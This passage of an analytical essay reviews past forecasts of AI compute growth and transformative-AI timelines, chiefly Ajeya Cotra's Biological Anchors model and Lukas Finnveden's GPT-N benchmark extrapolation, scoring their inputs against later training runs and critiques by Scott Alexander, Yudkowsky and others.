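Still, $490 million is at least a hundred times what GPT-3 cost, and the practical obstacles proved weaker than the report suggested. The largest cluster it described, for Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing model, had 4,480 chips, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000.

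Lohn and Musser came closest with their estimate of GPT-4's training compute. They assumed the model would have 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and used OpenAI's 2020 scaling formula to calculate that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The best estimate for the real model is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half as much. The agreement is partly luck, because their model would have been trained on only about 370 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla paper showed two months later that training such a large model on so few tokens wasted compute. Although their cost estimate of about $200 million made such a model seem affordable, they judged that OpenAI was turning away from training bigger models.

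The forecasts erred most in inferring slower progress from slower compute growth. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, effective compute grew about 14-fold a year between 2012 and 2018. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, and if methods improved 3-fold a year, effective compute grew about 12.6-fold a year. So better methods made up for most of the slowdown, which Lohn and Musser had thought unlikely. The comparison is rough, because the older efficiency figure comes from image models and the newer one from language models. If efficiency grew between 2-fold and 6-fold a year, effective compute in the later period grew about 8-fold to 25-fold a year. From 2024, reasoning models added gains that neither training compute nor this measure of efficiency captures.

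The CSET forecast was right about the trend but underestimated progress. It did not predict that AI would stop improving, but it predicted that the biggest general-purpose models would matter less, and these models produced most of the advances of the next four years. Its policy advice also aged badly, because access to compute became more important to the leading companies.

Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla avoided most of these errors in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, also from 2022. They accepted the argument that spending can't outgrow the economy for long, but started from the six-month doubling time instead of the 3.4-month one. They estimated how long this fast growth could last before compute returned to its older pace of doubling about every 20 months, and did not assume that AI progress would end when the fast growth did.

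The same argument still implies that growth in spending must slow well before 2034. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach $30 trillion, roughly the size of today's US economy, in about that year.

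## Biological Anchors: Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra also expected the size of the economy to limit spending on training runs, but she built that limit into a model of when AI would transform the economy. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Her draft report of July 2020, known as Bio Anchors, became the best-known forecast of its kind. Her technical advisers were Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though she said the conclusions were her own.

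Cotra was forecasting a change in the economy, a higher bar than a machine as intelligent as a person. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster, raising world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

For each year up to 2100, the model compares the training compute that a developer could afford with the compute that a transformative model would need. Developers can afford more as they spend more and as a dollar buys more FLOP, and they need less as algorithms improve. Cotra was very unsure of the compute requirement, so she described it with a probability distribution:

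chance of transformative AI by year t = chance that (requirement with 2020 methods ÷ efficiency gain by t) ≤ spending in t × FLOP per dollar in t

### Six anchors and their weights

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra made six rough estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI. She based each on a quantity from biology and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

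| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a child growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network learns from feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback comes after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
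| Long-horizon network | Feedback comes after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles the whole evolution of animal brains | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is even higher | none given | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over the billion seconds from birth to age 32, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text but was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language.

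The evolution anchor covers the 10¹⁶ seconds or so since animals first had neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time and each doing 10,000 operations a second:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives this figure as 10⁴⁵, but the report has 10⁴¹. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, re-estimated it from thermodynamics and got upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, slightly lower than the report's figure.

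The three network anchors share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own thinking time, and P is its number of parameters. H is the horizon, or how long the model must act before its performance can be scored. K × Pᵅ is the number of such attempts needed for training. Cotra took α to be about 0.8 from the scaling laws of the time, though the Chinchilla result later suggested 1. For a transformative model, she set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

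Her own worked example is smaller. Suppose a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in brain size has to learn how to pick up an unfamiliar video game in an hour:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and Cotra thought the cost explained why nobody had done it. Three years later, GPT-4's training used about that much compute, but on text. By 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out nearly all the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, after a general training run that was almost certainly much larger. Nobody seems to have tried the cheaper, specialised training run.

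Finally, Cotra cut the low end of the distributions, ruling out anything below 10²³ FLOP and giving less weight to everything up to 10²⁷. She argued that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's.

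The market turned out to be a poor guide. GPT-4's training run, far larger than anyone had paid for by 2020, fell well inside the range of compute whose probability Cotra had reduced. GPT-4 and its successors created an industry with more than $100 billion in annualized revenue, but they did not transform the economy in her sense, so the adjustment did little harm to her forecast.

### How long is the task?

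Cotra was least sure about the horizon input, which ranged from one second to about 32 years. The median requirement for the long-horizon network is ten million times that for the short-horizon one.

Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills quickly. Evolution gave people that ability by selecting on the outcomes of whole lifetimes, so training might also have to judge a model by how well it learned over months or years. If so, each training example would take an enormous amount of computation.

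She also listed ways around this. People could reward actions that usually lead to good results later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning, have it combine many of them to reach a difficult decision, and then train it to imitate the result. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones. Cotra expected these methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she thought they were more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

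Developers now train reasoning models to string short steps together, and this worked sooner than Cotra's forecast expected. METR's measurements also show that models can complete software tasks that take a person many hours, although most of their training consists of predicting the next token. This is evidence for the forecast's shorter training horizons, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check the result.

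Alexander instead thinks the same measurements rule out the "seconds" anchor, because models are not transformative even though they can already do tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act before it gets feedback in training. A model could learn entirely from feedback at short intervals and still do day-long tasks.

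### The other inputs and the results

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total gain by 2100 at 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network, 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon network and 100,000-fold for evolution.

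According to Epoch AI, these inputs give an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that she also ran the model with more conservative inputs, which gave a median of 2090, and more aggressive inputs, which gave 2040. All three versions assume that nothing from outside the field, such as strict regulation, interrupts progress.

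In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. In August 2022 she put its probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given only about 15% by 2036. She had since lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, come to think short-horizon training more promising, and seen faster progress than she expected.

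Nobody can score these dates yet, and slow adoption could still make 2050 look reasonable. Most people who call the forecast a failure, including Alexander, judge it as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, which is an easier target. We can score the inputs, though, because the model includes a forecast for 2025.

### The inputs in 2025

The actual figures below are for Grok 4, the largest training run of 2025 with a published estimate. The efficiency row uses the two-year doubling time that Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon network, her most heavily weighted anchor.

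| Input | Forecast for 2025 | Actual | Error (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | about $490 million | 0.3 too high |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 10¹⁸ | 0.4 too low |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.1 too low |
| Efficiency gain since 2020 | 5.7-fold | about 240-fold | 1.6 too low |
| Effective compute (2020 methods) | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.7 too low |

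Cotra's forecast of training compute was very accurate. In 2020 the largest published language model had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and she expected a run more than 1,000 times larger within five years. The accuracy was partly luck, because she made offsetting errors, overestimating spending and underestimating how much compute a dollar would buy. But both estimates were within a factor of three, when Thompson's group was warning that costs were about to become prohibitive.

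Alexander notes that the model ignored the length of training runs, which has been growing. The omission probably caused very little error, because Cotra forecast the cost of a whole run, which already includes the added cost of using the same chips for longer.

Her growth rates after 2025 look less accurate. She had spending on training runs doubling every two years, or growing 1.4-fold a year, while the cost of frontier runs has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. With cheaper chips included, her inputs imply that training compute grows 1.9-fold a year from 2025, against a recent trend of 5-fold. Too little is known about the runs of 2026 to say how far her forecast has already fallen behind.

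### Where the efficiency figure came from

Nearly all of the error up to 2025 comes from efficiency, the input Cotra said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet's original accuracy. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. An older study of six fields, as Christiano summarised it for her, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

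Cotra then slowed the rate to a doubling of efficiency every 2 to 3.5 years. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on narrow benchmarks like ImageNet, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. She also thought such a model might need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. She warned of "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change the number.

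Over five years, Cotra's assumed doubling every two years gives a 5.7-fold gain, while the study's own rate gives about 13-fold. The measured gain in language models is about 240-fold. Her choice of a slower rate therefore accounts for 0.4 orders of magnitude of the error, and the other 1.3 would have remained if she had used the published rate.

Alexander blames the choice of task. Measured efficiency can grow ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019. Cotra also passed over a hint in the study. Hernandez and Brown had found faster gains for some language models and game-playing systems than for image classifiers, as a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out.

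Epoch AI's interval for the rate of efficiency improvement, 2-fold to 6-fold a year, implies that Cotra underestimated efficiency gains through 2025 by 0.8 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a rate of about 4-fold a year, based on very few data points from successive models in the Chinese Qwen family.

### Does one parameter explain the whole miss?

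Alexander concludes that mis-estimating efficiency was enough to ruin the forecast. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, he writes, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. A simple way to test this is to assume that growth is constant and the requirement stays the same, so that the wait shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the growth rate:

30 years × log 3.6 ÷ log 10.7 ≈ 16 years

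That moves the date from 2050 to about 2036, still several years later than the dates around 2030 that Alexander thinks plausible.

This calculation wrongly assumes a constant growth rate. Thirty years of 3.6-fold annual growth would multiply effective compute by almost 10¹⁷, but Cotra's medium-horizon requirement is only 10¹¹ times GPT-3's compute. Effective compute in her model must therefore grow more slowly than 3.6-fold a year for most of that period. Growth slows because spending stops rising at 1% of GDP and efficiency reaches its ceiling.

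The table gives a rough reconstruction with those limits, showing when a developer could first afford the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. It uses Cotra's other inputs, with US GDP starting at $21 trillion in 2020 and growing 3% a year. The reconstruction stops trends abruptly at their ceilings, whereas her spreadsheet slows them gradually, and it uses a single compute requirement instead of her whole distribution. Both simplifications make the starting date earlier than her median.

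| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Spending grows 3.5-fold a year, with the 1% limit kept | 2044 |
| Efficiency grows 3-fold a year, with the 1,000-fold ceiling kept | 2044 |
| Efficiency grows 3-fold a year, with no ceiling | 2032 |
| Efficiency as above, and spending grows 3.5-fold a year up to the limit | 2030 |

Correcting the efficiency rate does not change the forecast date if the ceiling stays. Efficiency and spending both reach their limits by the 2040s, and faster growth only gets them there sooner. After that, the date depends almost entirely on the price of computing. Removing the ceiling as well moves the date 12 years earlier, to 2032. If efficiency grew 2-fold or 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the date would be 2036 or 2029, respectively.

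Cotra's ceiling on efficiency gains is now hard to defend. At 3-fold a year, efficiency will have grown about 730-fold between 2020 and the end of 2026, close to the 1,000-fold she allowed for the rest of the century. Still, gains in predicting text may not all carry over to a transformative model, which was part of her reason for caution.

Alexander's diagnosis holds up if "efficiency" includes the ceiling as well as the rate, and the rough version reaches about 2032 with the requirement unchanged. Faster spending would bring the date forward by only two more years, and that last row makes the doubtful assumption that a single training run will cost more than $200 billion by 2030.

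The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, would continue. Alexander says he never entirely understood the objection, because the model has many background assumptions and is still useful for turning them into a date. The table makes the objection easier to understand, because with the original ceilings in place, the price of computing determines the answer for a requirement in the middle of Cotra's range. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

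Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism in 2022. He argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute required but fixed values for the price of compute and the growth of efficiency. With a distribution over efficiency growth, it would have put more probability on early dates. Cotra's median moved by ten years under her aggressive inputs, but her best guess still gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2030.

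### Davidson's model and its 2025 rerun

Alexander also relies on a rerun of a related model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Bio Anchors to include AI that helps with research. In his model, AI becomes able to do a growing share of economic tasks. As it takes over research tasks, it speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, which lets it take over more tasks. Investors also spend more once they see what it can do. The model forecasts when AI will be able to do all the tasks that people were paid to do in 2020, at a competitive cost.

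John Crox made two changes in a rerun published in 2025. Crox raised growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, and cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP, counted with 2022 methods, to 2 × 10³². The lower requirement came from Crox's estimate that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox worked out how much compute was left from Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute.

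| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then averaged several scenarios, some with slower growth later in the decade, and arrived at about 2030. Alexander says this comes from putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but those numbers alone give late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which moves the date further than faster growth does. It also has much weaker support, because nobody has a good measurement of the share of research tasks that AI could do in 2024. Crox himself thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible.

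Alexander and Crox also give different growth figures for what look like the same quantities. For measured growth, both multiply a 3-fold gain in efficiency by the growth in training compute. Alexander takes that growth to be 3.6-fold and gets 10.7, while Crox takes it to be about 4-fold and gets 12. Epoch AI's latest estimate of 5-fold would give 15, but which of the three is used would make very little difference to a calculated date.

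The forecast figures of 3.6 and 2.5 probably cover different periods. Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, the same as Davidson's starting value, but about 3.7-fold a year averaged over the 2020s, which include the rapid rise in spending to $1 billion. Alexander gives 3.6 as a single rate for both forecasters, but it is a fair description of only the first decade of Cotra's forecast. He also gives 3.6 as the measured growth rate of training compute.

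### Was the requirement wrong?

Many critics think the main mistake was the estimate of how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament, calls the distribution of 2020 compute requirements "a very important driver" of the results. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's structure but adjusted its inputs, most importantly this estimate, and got a median of about 2030.

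Alexander argues that the strange anchors, such as the one that depends on nematodes, make almost no difference because the highest and lowest cancel out. He says that keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the results. His arithmetic is right, but it is weak support for the medium-horizon anchor, which also depends on a guess about the brain, a guess about horizons and an extrapolation of scaling laws over many orders of magnitude. Alexander himself can't tell whether the average was close to the truth because the method works or because Cotra was lucky.

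Training Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor. Yet the economy has not been transformed, which supports Cotra's decision to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon median in 2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030, so the next few years should help to test the forecast.

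If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, that ability would require about 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's central figure would then be more than three orders of magnitude too high, a larger error than her error on efficiency so far. If such AI arrives in the early 2030s instead, her central figure was about right. The comparison slightly favours the critics, because AI that can replace researchers would come before 30% economic growth. Crox's lower requirement also supports the critics, but his estimate rests on a guess about automation.

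### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's approach in a 2021 essay. Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Yudkowsky didn't believe that we can work out how much compute an artificial mind needs from a brain's computation, because the two may use it in completely different ways. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. Better algorithms reduce the cost of something people already know how to do, but no amount of spending on the methods of 1900 would have produced an aeroplane.

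He concluded that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find one before then. Either deep learning would pay off quickly or something else would replace it, and either way, he expected transformative AI before 2050. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right about the date and that deep learning did pay off quickly.

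It is less clear whether a new approach has appeared. Alexander considers reasoning models too small a change to count, since their effect would hardly show on a scale of 11 or 12 orders of magnitude. But benchmark scores have risen much faster since reasoning models appeared, and Cotra's model did not include test-time compute. It could, however, have included the reduction in training compute, roughly tenfold on some tests, as an efficiency gain, and a tenfold gain is far too small to make the calculation irrelevant.

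Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report on other grounds. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. He argued that evolution's total computation is a generous estimate of what developers would need, because evolution was wasteful and developers can design the training. Cotra put the chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI at about 90%. Karnofsky reasoned that if developers can get anywhere near that much computation this century, they are likely to build it in that time.

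That argument has held up well, and many people would have disputed its conclusion in 2020. But it only limits how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. The report also gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and readers who took that year as the earliest it could arrive now have good reason to doubt it.

### Did the conclusion come first?

A reader commenting on the post-mortem at Astral Codex Ten suggested a harsher explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the answer before the calculation. In the reader's view, if Cotra had used a higher rate of efficiency gains, she would have adjusted another input until the result sounded reasonable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and noted that Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra herself had said that most of the changes came from thinking more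 and talking to people rather than from events.

Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said the study of image classifiers was almost the only evidence on efficiency in 2020, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another number, and even rounding it up would have left the forecast much too late. The reader answered that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of them a straightforward increase in the efficiency rate, so she must have had other reasonable choices in 2020.

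The report gives some support to both sides. Several of Cotra's judgement calls pushed the date later. She slowed the efficiency rate, removed the lowest compute requirements, and left the evolution anchor where it was although she thought people could improve on evolution in several obvious ways. She openly called that last decision an "easy fudge" to make up for things she might have missed. But her spending forecast was bold for 2020, and someone who wanted an unremarkable answer could easily have chosen a lower figure. Fear of overclaiming would have led to the same choices as social pressure, so we can't tell from the record which it was.

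Yudkowsky has since directed a similar complaint at the foundation. In the discussion of his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter agreed that the typical view at Open Philanthropy around 2020 put the median about 30 years away. The commenter added that the foundation had published reports with other conclusions, including a much longer timeline and the shorter one from Davidson's model, to advance the debate rather than to promote a date.

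### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, and she has recently forecast the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, and she gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. At the time, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours at that success rate.

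Seven weeks later, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, METR's figure after correcting an error in its original estimate of 14.5. The benchmark had so few long tasks left that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

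The mistake she described resembles the efficiency error of 2020. She had started from a rule of thumb of about two doublings a year, based on the average rate since 2019, although task lengths had doubled every 3.5 months during 2025. Extending the 2025 rate would have given a forecast of 54 hours. She concluded that she should have based her forecast for the next year on the previous year rather than the previous seven.

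In January she had also estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and she kept that estimate in March. She counted research as fully automated if a company could fire all its technical staff and lose only 25% of its speed. She thought this was much more likely to happen in the next three to five years than in 2026, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. But she wrote that, for the first time, she could see no solid trend that would rule it out.

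## Extrapolating GPT-3: Lukas Finnveden's benchmark forecast

Cotra had to guess how much compute a transformative model would need, because nobody could measure it. In December 2020, five months after her draft, the researcher Lukas Finnveden published a forecast that relied more on measurements. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, he extended the trend in test scores from GPT-3 and its smaller versions to models that didn't exist yet, and estimated what near-perfect scores would cost.

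### Putting the scores on one scale

Finnveden's data came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI had trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and given them all the same tests. For most tests, the prompt contained solved examples, sometimes as many as 100, followed by a new question. The models had no extra training for the tests.

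Finnveden grouped the tests into eleven categories, including trivia, translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. In one test, HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible ending to a short description of an everyday event. In another, WinoGrande, it has to work out who a pronoun refers to, for instance which of two people had less time to get ready if one woke at six and the other at nine.

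A score of 60% is poor on a test with two options and good on one with ten, so he rescaled each score between chance and the best possible result:

rescaled score = (score − chance) ÷ (maximum − chance)

He usually had to guess the maximum. Where researchers had measured human performance, he put it about five percentage points higher. People score 94% on WinoGrande, so its maximum was 99%, and chance is 50%. GPT-3 scored 77.7%:

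(77.7 − 50) ÷ (99 − 50) ≈ 57%

He then averaged the tests within each category and gave every category equal weight. Arithmetic alone had ten tests, and GPT-3's scores on them had jumped suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only about half the time, while the largest model almost never missed one. In a plain average of all the tests, that jump made progress seem to speed up. Equal weights mostly removed this effect, but they also made a single test of word analogies count as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests.

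Most categories had improved at similar, steady rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool a language model, and only the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance on the hardest ones. Finnveden thought that scores on arithmetic and scrambling jumped because these are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the method. If the tasks that matter most to the economy are just as narrow, he wrote, further scaling could bring surprises.

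### Why he plotted against loss

OpenAI had plotted scores against the number of parameters. Finnveden thought extending this chart would be misleading, because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far more text than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore scored unusually well for their size, which made the trend line too flat to extend to much bigger models, since those would be trained on more text.

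A model's loss depends on both its size and the amount of text it was trained on, so he plotted scores against the logarithm of the loss and used a scaling law to estimate what it would cost to train a model to each level of loss. This assumes that two models with the same loss will get about the same scores, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Later work by Lourie, Hu and Cho gives good reason to doubt this for single tests. The assumption is safer for averages over many tests. When Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applied the same approach to past models, its predictions of average scores were off by about 6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in compute.

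He fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to each category except ANLI:

rescaled score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is minus the logarithm of the loss, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. It is hard to tell from early data where the curve will bend. His data points still seemed to lie roughly on a straight line, so he suspected that the sigmoids would underestimate progress. He also fitted straight lines, which he expected to reach scores above 90% too early.

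### From loss to dollars

Kaplan and colleagues had published one formula for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and another for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens until it stops improving. The two formulas contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters, where the compute formula gives a total too small for the model to process all its training text even once. Finnveden therefore used the second formula and assumed that large models would process each token exactly once, which takes 6 × N × D FLOP.

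The cheapest way to reach a given loss under this formula is to increase D in proportion to N^0.74. Compute then grows as N^1.74, so 10,000 times the compute pays for a model about 200 times as large:

10,000^(1/1.74) ≈ 200

He priced compute at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a little over twice Cotra's figure, because he thought language models used chips efficiently.

Finnveden's formula puts GPT-3 at about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI actually used. He explained this by saying that a model of GPT-3's size has to read its text several times to get the full benefit. "Three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3" could therefore be measured from GPT-3's actual compute or from its place on his curve. He meant the actual compute, because at his prices a billion dollars buys 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 800 times GPT-3's 3 × 10²³, or 2.9 orders of magnitude more. All the distances below are measured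 from GPT-3's actual compute, and each would be about 0.8 orders of magnitude longer if measured from its place on the curve.

### The forecast

| What the estimate assumes | Compute compared with GPT-3 | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| The least that might bring near-optimal scores, with 2020 methods and prices | about 1,000 times | $1 billion |
| More likely than not enough, with 2020 methods and prices | 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
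| The same goal, allowing for better methods and possible data shortages | | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| The same goal, after 5 to 10 more years of cheaper hardware | | $1 billion to $10 billion |

Finnveden said he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute were enough. He didn't name a year in which anyone would train such a model, but the last row implies that a large technology company could afford one between 2025 and 2030.

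Finnveden looked for obstacles and found none that seemed decisive. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held about a trillion tokens, and he thought developers could find at least ten times that in books and other parts of the web. He was right. Google reportedly trained PaLM-2 on 3.6 trillion tokens in 2023, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion in 2024.

Finnveden expected a model with near-optimal benchmark scores to be more than good enough to automate three kinds of work that Cotra had listed: customer service and telemarketing, personal-assistant work such as scheduling and booking, and research-assistant work such as copy-editing, finding citations and writing routine code. He thought companies might still take years to put it to use. He thought such a model probably would not automate most economic activity or otherwise transform society, and that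 it would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

The 2020 curves had only one clean test, which came from Google's PaLM results, published in April 2022. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden compared the results with his curves in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), keeping the curves fitted only to GPT-3's data. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so he estimated it from the model's size and training data.

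On average, PaLM was on the curve. It was above the curve on SuperGLUE, on it for common sense and reading, and below it for trivia, pronouns and filling in missing words. Finnveden pointed out that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the curve, so the result was a little disappointing. It was also an easy test, since the forecast extended to a million times GPT-3's compute and PaLM used only eight times as much.

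In his May 2023 update, Finnveden replaced the Kaplan formula with the Chinchilla one and fitted the curves to PaLM as well as GPT-3. The results for PaLM-2 and GPT-4 therefore test the revised forecast, not the 2020 one. PaLM-2 was roughly on trend, but its size and training data were known only from a leak, and his estimates of its compute differed by a factor of more than three.

GPT-4 was harder to compare with the forecast because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave scores for only four of the more than twenty tests Finnveden used. The scores below are rescaled by his rule, with 100% as the maximum on every test except WinoGrande.

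| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3, rescaled | GPT-4, rescaled | GPT-4 against the revised curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions, harder set) | 51.5% | 96.3% | 35% | 95% | above |
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | 95.3% | 72% | 94% | on it |
| WinoGrande | 77.7% | 87.5% | 57% | 77% | below |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.5 | 80.9 | 37% | 81% | below |

The average was on trend. Finnveden had expected slightly better, because he plotted GPT-4 by its raw compute without adjusting for improved methods.

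GPT-4's training used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3's, less than the 100-fold increase Finnveden had thought unlikely to be enough. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on two of the four tests, and its HellaSwag score was within half a point of the human score. These scores are from the base model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, so they come from the kind of training the forecast covered.

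### Why Chinchilla moved two forecasts in opposite directions

The Chinchilla formula shows how short of text GPT-3 was. Its loss above the unavoidable minimum comes to:

406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 ≈ 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31

About four-fifths of that comes from the shortage of text. By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would reach 0.31 with about 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

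Finnveden's forecast depends on how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, so if that amount falls, the forecast predicts every score sooner. One commenter compared the published curves by eye and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden thought that was too simple, because his formula already increased text faster than Kaplan's standard advice and so included part of the reduction. The two teams that published the curves had also measured loss on different text, so their numbers weren't comparable. His 2023 conversion accounted for this difference and still showed faster progress than the old version, even before he added any new models.

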